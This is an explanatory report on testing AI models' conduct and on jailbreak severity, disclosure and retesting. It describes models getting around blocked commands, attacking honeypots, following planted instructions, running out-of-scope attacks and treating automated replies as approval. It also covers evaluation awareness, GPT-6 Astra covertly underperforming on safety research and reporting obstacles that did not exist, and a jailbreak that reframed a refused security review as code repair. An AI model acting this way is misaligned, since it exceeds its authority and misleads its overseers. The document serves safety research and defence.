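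OpenAI's own tests apply this kind of pressure in several ways. In one, a second model has just blocked the assistant's command as unsafe. In another, the assistant meets an obstacle such as an access error. A third uses a honeypot, a tempting target planted where the model should not look. OpenAI placed honeypots beside its hardest cyber problems after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In a fourth, the assistant finds a message board where other agents have left improper instructions. The last set gives the assistant ambiguous office work and a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

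| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access error | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Mounting a substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Causing an unintended outcome, such as a data leak | 8.0% | 3.0% |

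The high failure rates for Sol make Astra's zeros more informative, because they show that the tests can catch misbehavior. OpenAI also built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. The company warns that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. The honeypot test, for instance, used only two planted services.

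### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

AISI gave Astra a related temptation before its release and got the opposite ranking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but in a smaller set of tests.

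The model had to solve a difficult cyber exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool's responses, so the model could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. The 29.2% therefore describes the model's behavior, not that of the finished product, which has safeguards OpenAI designed to stop such attacks.

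The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In early AISI counts published in OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs under the original instructions, and in four of 49 when AISI added that anything not on the list was out of scope. The two starting rates, 12% and 52%, are so far apart that the runs probably used different selections of scenarios.

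In both comparisons, clear instructions prevent most of these attacks, but some still succeed. Four in 49 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 20%. Even the two failures in 500 count against a claim that Astra stays within what it is explicitly allowed to do. The results count much more strongly against a claim that Astra works out what its user would want without an explicit rule.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. A test that scored models on whether they ask first would have ranked Astra as the best behaved of the three. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply makes the result harder to interpret, since a real user might have said no. AISI could find out how much the reply mattered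 by repeating the runs with a refusal, no reply, and the same vague reply.

The institute's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the tests would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The institute's partial answer is that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went out of scope. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage.

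### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. They usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that lower setting. Given this much awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

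A simple calculation shows how much awareness could hide. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves with probability m when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × m, so m = observed rate / (1 − a).

If Astra gave false labels only in runs it didn't recognise as tests, the overall rate of 0.17% understates the rate in those runs. The rate there would be 0.34%, a small correction, if Astra recognised half of the runs, but 17% if it recognised 99% of them. Testers can't easily tell which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

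The chain of thought is also becoming less dependable. When OpenAI told models to change their written reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of moderate length. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also leave out its suspicions, although this result doesn't show that Astra does this without being asked.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless in ways it would avoid with real files. A model may also remark that it is probably being tested and then act as it would have anyway, so the share of runs with such remarks doesn't measure how often awareness changed the model's behavior.

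One response is to make the tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new ending, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring model then checked the endings for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's endings and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

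To check the realism, OpenAI asked a model to pick out the original ending from each pair. It chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a possible test, and Astra still received 57% fewer flags. This is a useful check, but it only accounts for awareness that the models put into words.

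The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model could be faking good conduct and still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. Another, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, questions whether some of Astra's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign. More tests of the same kind would not easily rule out either possibility. But OpenAI's tests are evidence against simpler faults such as haste and carelessness, which probably cause most of the misconduct in ordinary work.

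Testers may not be able to hide every clue that a scenario is a test. When AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox in 2026, the agent identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers could instead run each scenario twice, once with an obvious sign that it is a test and once with as few signs as they can manage. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs with the obvious sign and 12% of the others, they have learned that recognizing a test affects the model's behavior, and that 12% probably still underestimates how often it misbehaves when it sees no signs of a test. If the rates match, they have some reason to trust both.

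### Automated audits

Rare misconduct may appear in only a few scenarios out of thousands, but a human tester can write perhaps a few a day. An automated behavioural audit uses one AI model to play the users and tools around the model under test, and usually another to grade the transcripts. AISI built its version on Petri, an open-source audit tool, and added features that make the setting look more like a real workplace.

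Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. A refusal is at least visible, so the researcher knows the work hasn't been done.

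In April 2026, UK AISI reported on newer models with a harder test, which starts after sabotage has begun and measures whether the model carries on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The test exposes failures that would be too rare to find if it began before any sabotage. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research in use, because someone or something would have to start the sabotage first.

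AISI also found no sabotage when it ran the unprompted version of the audit on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra worked badly on safety research. According to their account, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

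OpenAI's researchers confirmed the pattern by giving Astra matched coding tasks and changing only the stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was making AI more capable. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such difference.

An audit that reads one transcript at a time could easily miss this, because poor work on a hard task looks the same whether or not the model was trying. The matched tasks revealed it, and the same design would work for other loyalty claims. For instance, to test whether an assistant serves its user impartially, testers could ask it to compare two products and change only which one its developer sells.

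People disagree about what the gap means. thezvi regards silent, selective sabotage of safety research as perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. If a developer had claimed that Astra works equally hard on any permitted task, the result would count against that claim whatever the motive. Testing a claim that the model has no hidden goals would require evidence about motive, which this test doesn't provide.

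Developers can also audit one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models and published the findings. In these exchanges, a company that didn't train the model tests it, though both companies still have commercial reasons to prefer some findings to others.

### The Supertrust proposal

All these tests treat trust as something a model has to earn. Mazzu (2024), in *Supertrust*, argues that this attitude is itself the danger. Mazzu assumes that people will eventually build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and will be unable to control it. Models learn from text full of human plans to control AI and fears of losing that control. Mazzu infers that they absorb distrust of humanity during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that later safety training can't reliably override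 it. A superintelligence with this distrust would see people as a threat, and might resist or retaliate.

The proposed remedy is to use pre-training to build mutual trust modelled on the bond between mother and child. The system would learn to regard humanity as its parent in the evolution of intelligence. It would also learn to make ethical judgements instead of following a fixed list of values, and to expect any controls on it to be temporary, like a parent's controls on a child.

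Mazzu's evidence is a short experiment on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Each model received the same prompt 1,000 times. The prompt asked for one-word answers to three questions: how humans are likely to act towards a future superintelligence, how it would instinctively respond, and what it would then do. The models mostly answered that humans would try to control it, that it would feel something like distrust or fear, and that it would resist or defend itself.

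This experiment provides weak support. The models were predicting the behaviour of an imaginary being, and a model can predict conflict without being disposed to it. The second and third questions also ask for consequences of the earlier answers, so a model that begins with "control" is more likely to end with "resist". A thousand answers to one prompt show little beyond how consistently the models respond to that prompt. Mazzu accepts that the experiment is only an illustration and rests the case on the argument.

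Even if pre-training on stories of conflict makes a model distrustful, pre-training on stories of family affection might not make it safe. Children sometimes deceive parents they love, and AI systems lack the evolutionary history that children share with their parents. Researchers could still test the proposal on smaller models by checking whether a model pre-trained on stories of family affection behaves better under pressure than one without that pre-training.

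A sustained campaign would first have to vary the pre-training. Researchers could train some models on added material about mutual trust, others on the same amount of neutral text, and a third group on material about cooperation that doesn't mention family. If the second and third groups did as well as the first, the family bond would not explain the first group's results. Each group would need several separately trained models, because thousands of runs on one pair would show only that those two models differ.

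Testers would then vary the pressure on the model. It could gain more or less by betraying its user, and it could either see that it is being monitored or detect no monitoring. The humans in the scenario could keep, postpone, or break their promise to lift a control, since trust that survives only while people behave perfectly would be little protection. An outsider could also claim to speak for humanity and ask for help, because a model that trusts people by default may be easier to exploit. Each test should run before and after the usual safety training, to check Mazzu's claim about which stage matters.

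A test does not need a huge number of runs if the effect is large. For example, if betrayal fell from 5% of runs to 2%, about 600 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, ignoring variation between separately trained models. A good result would apply only to models of the size tested, whereas Mazzu's claim is about superintelligence, which no current campaign can test directly.

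If the theory is right that signs of distrust make models dangerous, a long campaign of traps and false promises could damage the trust it is meant to measure, especially if the transcripts end up in later training data. Mazzu allows temporary controls, so the theory doesn't rule out testing. Researchers could keep the transcripts away from future models and compare models that have learned about such campaigns with models that haven't.

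### How far jailbreak methods carry over

The strongest argument for using jailbreak methods to test conduct claims is that obvious tests of conduct miss the same kinds of failure as obvious tests of jailbreak resistance. Finding Astra's 17 false labels took thousands of runs, just as finding a jailbreak that rarely works takes many attempts. OpenAI repeatedly revised its message-board test to provoke bad behaviour, which is effectively an adaptive attack. An older model that is known to fail can serve as the undefended baseline. A hostile user may also be part of the threat, for example by trying to persuade a company's assistant to lie to the company's managers.

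One objection to testing honesty and loyalty under sustained attack is that the search may rely on unrealistic scenarios. A tester looking for jailbreaks may send any text, since a real attacker could send it too. But when no attacker is involved, a tester who tries 10,000 increasingly strange scenarios until the model lies has shown that the model isn't honest in every possible situation, which few people would have claimed. The failure matters to users only if they could encounter a similar scenario.

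Searching harder can also make a campaign less effective. As testers add temptations, coincidences and easy opportunities to misbehave, the scenario looks less like ordinary work, and the model becomes more likely to recognise it as a test. In Kaur's terms, recognition lowers q₁, the chance that a campaign exposes an unsafe system. If a campaign would expose 90% of dishonest models that didn't recognise the test, but half of all dishonest models would recognise it and behave well, q₁ falls to 45%. A campaign that finds no dishonesty then reduces the odds of dishonesty to 55% of their original value, rather than to 10%.

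The methods are therefore worth carrying over with two changes. Testers should limit the search to situations that could plausibly arise in use, perhaps by starting from real tasks and changing one thing at a time. And they should usually test a claim about a rate, since "never" is too much to ask of conduct across every situation. A testable version might be:

> No more than one in 10,000 routine coding tasks inside the company will involve the assistant doing something that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

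Testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to support a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and the model would have to be unable to distinguish those tasks from real work. OpenAI's simulation was large enough, but Astra had 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about six in 10,000. Some of the flags may be false alarms. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of ten or more real failures in that many tasks, so reading the 34 flagged transcripts and counting the real failures could do much to settle whether the claim holds.

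## After an attack succeeds: severity, disclosure, repair and retest

When a red team gets past a system's safeguards, the developer has to work out how much harm the attack could do, whom to tell, and how to tell whether a repair has worked. In June 2026 Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had no agreed way to decide any of this, and a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's most capable public model offline for 19 days.

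### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

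The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show that the suspension lasted 19 days. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. News reports give lengths from two to three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Willison (2026) quotes a description of their method by Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, added new code with deliberately planted ones, and asked several Claude models for a security review. Fable 5 refused, and the researchers then presented the job as ordinary code repair. Through several manual steps, they turned the results into scripts that test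 the repairs.

Anthropic thought this was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling models for findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

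Anthropic says the government's letter gave no technical details. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* interprets the concern as being that a jailbreak could give the wrong people access to a frontier model's hacking ability. That ability may be considerable. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

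Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence and draft a shared severity scale. Anthropic's account does not include Amazon's rating of the finding.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what the technique could do. Many models can find simple vulnerabilities, so testing the rewording on those can't show whether it would also have led Fable 5 to a vulnerability that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testers could have tried it on a few of these harder vulnerabilities. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test. The company may have been judging the harm in the output Amazon got, while the government worried about what someone else might get with the same technique.

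### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating comes from adding scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
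- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor. If one extra point tripled the risk, two would multiply it by nine. Capability gain is an exception, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a standard database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

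Reviewers can raise the computed rating but can't lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick repair, if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open problem, or if a narrow technique produces something very dangerous. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so its total could look modest even if half the world's companies used the vulnerable software.

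Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool built into many programs. It became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds it at that time, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. If a present-day model produces the same output after the same kind of jailbreak, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. Scoring then stops at CJS-0, even if the technique is public and a beginner could use it.

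A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison. The rating can also go up. A technique scores zero for discoverability while one trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. The same technique may offer a larger capability gain if it also works on a more capable successor model.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools is reasonable for deciding what to fix first. But if one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, that model becomes a widely available tool, and jailbreaks of every other company's models look less serious. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, and Grok 4.5 was cheap to break in FAR.AI's search. Each developer could then correctly say that jailbreaks of its own models add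 little, even though together those jailbreaks give attackers many options.

The rating also depends heavily on who scores the capability gain. Under Anthropic's rules, its comparison with weaker models would probably put the Amazon finding at CJS-0. Someone who thought the same technique could expose harder vulnerabilities would score it higher. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't settle that disagreement, because a scorer can get a low rating by choosing low scores at the start.

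### What the Frontier Model Forum kept and changed

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in autumn 2026. It kept Anthropic's four axes under slightly different names, the comparison to existing tools, and the restriction to cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum.

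The Forum scores each axis from zero to three, while capability gain on Anthropic's scale goes up to four. The Forum combines capability gain and scope into a severity score and the other two axes into a likelihood score, then adds the two to get a rating from low to critical. The end points of the two scales also differ.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Top score: the output matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up | Top score: the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
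| Breadth, or scope | Zero: works on a single vulnerability | Zero: works for one action or target. Top score: works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher scores: the model does more of the work | Zero: a skilled person has to steer it. Top score: a novice can use it with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Zero: takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment |

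The Forum's top score for capability gain is easier to test than Anthropic's, because a red team can run the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on a version without safeguards, then compare the results. Anthropic's version needs experts to judge whether the output would speed up their own work, though this is closer to what matters.

Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the Forum's score. Getting a model to flood a website with traffic, for example, gives an attacker little, because black-market services already sell this. The Forum also says that developers should still deal with a problem that scores zero, through ordinary policies and security practices. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, the Forum advises against relying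 on the framework.

### Criticism of scales written by developers

Resilient Cyber objects that a company that rates the flaws in its own products will have trouble persuading outsiders that the ratings are fair. The objection was to Anthropic's plan, but it also applies to the Frontier Model Forum, which lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be owned by an independent security organisation such as OWASP, which is already developing one for AI systems. Resilient Cyber's author discloses having helped to found the OWASP project.

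A second objection comes from experience with software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each software vulnerability from 0 to 10, and for years US federal agencies used it to decide what to repair and how quickly. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS severity leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that includes such facts.

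Similarly, neither jailbreak scale has an axis for what the model is connected to. A technique that works on a shop's customer-service chatbot is far more dangerous if it also works on an agent that can change the company's live systems. Developers have one advantage over software companies here, because they can search their own logs for signs that people are using a technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so it can study jailbreaks.

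Severity scales written by outsiders can also be flawed. 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks, bases 25% of its score on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of harmful subjects the technique works on, and 30% on the quality of the output. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, which scores 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak that worked on every subject with 100% quality, but only on the most dangerous of the ten models, would score 6.65. The formula is useful for finding weaknesses that models share, but it doesn't measure uplift.

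### Reporting a jailbreak

For decades, software security has had a standard way to report vulnerabilities. The finder tells the company privately, the company repairs the product, and both stay silent for a limited time, usually a few months, before publishing. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports, coordinated repairs when several companies share a vulnerability, and published advisories, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

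Jailbreaks fit this arrangement poorly. Once a software company fixes a vulnerability, publishing the details does little harm to customers who have installed the fix. A repair to a chatbot may only make a technique work less often, so it is less clear when to publish. A transcript containing instructions for a weapon is just as dangerous after the repair as before. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using the unrepaired version.

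Developers may also fail to reproduce a real jailbreak, since a prompt that succeeded once often fails when someone sends it again. The finder should therefore report how many times they tried the prompt, how many times it succeeded, and the model's version and settings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must be accepted into them and sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent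 SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Even established testers have trouble getting developers to act on their findings. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, says that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide alone when to act. Both writers have an interest in better treatment and pay for people like themselves, but their complaints about secrecy are easy to check because they quote the programmes' own rules. Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits is less well supported, since a small or disorganised safety team could equally leave an email unanswered.

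Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out, saying that repairing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, a developer that knows about a jailbreak it can't repair quickly could still restrict access or watch for people using it.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened an unpaid reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected companies what they found, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers and from other developers. They accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but think researchers should be free to describe a finding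 in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long repairs take. If one had existed in June, Anthropic might have received the written evidence along with the government instead of hearing about it when the order arrived. But a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many of the most capable models, so a theft from it could be worse than a leak from any one company. A small version already exists in FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, although developers can choose whether to respond.

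### Blocking a prompt or repairing a class

A developer that receives a jailbreak can block the exact prompt, but an attacker can get around the block by changing a few words. The developer can also train a filter to recognise the technique in other wordings. The most lasting repair removes the weakness that the technique exploits, as Constitutional Classifiers++ tried to do by evaluating answers in context.

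Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 and says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That may be less protection than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying, though Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter blocks the same request disguised another way.

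When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could produce the same results. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, the repair therefore mostly changes which model responds. The repair would matter more if the same rewording could also have exposed vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 can't find. The comparison with weaker models didn't rule this out.

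The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. People rely on coding assistants largely to fix insecure code, and Moussouris thought it absurd to treat such requests as jailbreaks. Users who can't get their code fixed may switch to a model with weaker safeguards or leave the code insecure. A developer should therefore measure a repair's harms as carefully as its benefits.

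Before making the repair public, the developer should also search past traffic for the technique. If people were using it before the report came in, the developer may need to close accounts and warn victims. Anthropic has 30 days of records, so it can search back only that far.

### Testing the repaired system

A developer will learn very little by rerunning only the reported prompt. A fuller retest has several parts, and each can expose a different problem.

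| What testers run | What a bad result would show |
|---|---|
| The original attack, many times | The repair only lowers the success rate |
| New wordings of the same technique, hidden from the people who made the repair | The repair recognises the old examples but not the technique |
| Every attack that has worked before | An old weakness has survived or returned |
| Harmless requests that resemble the attack | The repair blocks legitimate work |
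| Attacks by people who have not tested the system before | A different technique still works |

The hidden wordings matter because a developer usually trains the new filter on the attack it is meant to stop. Testers should also avoid copying the style of the training examples, because a determined attacker may phrase things differently.

Testers should rerun old attacks on new models as well as on repaired ones. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. An attacker who already had the jailbreak could use it as soon as the new model came out. This one case doesn't show how common the problem is, or whether DeepSeek knew about it. But rerunning a known attack takes so little work that developers have little excuse for releasing a model without doing it.

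Some outside organisations also test models against known attacks. 0DIN runs every attack that has ever worked against each model it tests and tracks how many still work. It counted 11 before Fable 5's return and planned to count again afterwards. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that lists attacks a frontier model should withstand. All of them are already public, and at least some developers already block each one. Failing such a test is a clear warning, but passing mainly shows that the developer has kept up with published attacks.

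Retesting needs fresh attackers because everyone involved in a repair knows the old attack and tends to look for similar ones. A different group can find what the first one missed, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for the model, but days after those results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found one that got it to help with cyberattacks.

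No developer can run a nine-week campaign after every change to a filter. After a small change, it could run everything in the table except the fresh attackers within a few days, and save the fresh attackers for a new model, a redesigned filter or a regularly scheduled test. Until then, it should claim only what the shorter test supports. Anthropic trained and tested its new filter in less than 18 days. That was enough time to show that the filter blocks Amazon's technique, but not to run a campaign like the sample plan, which gives each expert 30 working days to look for another way in.

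## Reporting the campaign so that a reader can judge it

Suppose a developer announces that a dozen experts attacked its assistant for weeks and failed to break it. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how skilled the experts were, whether the product's filters were on, and whether the developer left out an earlier test that went badly.

No published standard fully covers the reporting of a sustained campaign. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, come closest, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote the criteria for fixed sets of questions and warn that meeting them is not enough for red teaming. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and official bodies, excludes red teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices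 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft American guide that is also about benchmarks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, discusses attack testing, but mostly as general principles. The usual template for model cards also has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, according to *EvalCards* (2025).

### The fields

Research on red teaming supplies some of what this guidance lacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions. These included the attackers' expertise, incentives and time, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five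 open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined it. The experiment did not test human attackers. The examples and definitions also came from only five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate from other differences between the texts.

The result of a failed campaign is hard to interpret without the instructions given to the attackers, because those instructions may have steered everyone away from an attack that would have worked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results are uninterpretable without the instructions. That is too strong for a confirmed jailbreak, which refutes a claim of "never" whatever the attacker was told.

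Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why a success rate needs a precise definition. Some jailbreak studies compare a rate based on single attempts with one that counts a request as broken if any of many attempts works. This is like comparing one drug's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. They want testers to specify the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, and how attempts are combined into one rate.

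Three other works suggest fields to include. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether testers ran an evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, and who restricted publication. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a record for each finding that contains the severity, the prompt and response, the attack strategy, and a link to the full conversation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which discusses red teams that break into AI companies' networks, recommends deciding in advance how to handle weaknesses that the team finds but can't exploit.

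The standard below combines these sources. "Proposed here" marks what the published guidance does not supply.

| Field | What to state | Why readers need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The behaviour, the threat model, and the result that would refute the claim | Without it, either side can redefine failure afterwards | McCaslin and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
| Version and settings | The exact model, its settings, and any changes during the test | Small differences can change the result | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
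| Safeguards on | Every active refusal, filter and account check | A result for the bare model doesn't describe the product | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Attackers | Their number, skill, pay and instructions | Failure by weak or unmotivated attackers is poor evidence | Feffer and colleagues |
| Access | What attackers could see and what they knew about the defence | Customers may be unable to repeat an attack that needed more access | Chouldechova and colleagues |
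| Budget | Hours, queries, money and calendar time, both planned and spent | A campaign that ended early supports a weaker claim | Limits: Feffer and colleagues. Planned against spent: proposed here |
| Attempts per request | How many there were, and how they combine into one success | A low rate per attempt can become a high rate per request | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Adaptation | Which attacks changed in response to the target | Static attacks have repeatedly missed serious weaknesses | Proposed here |
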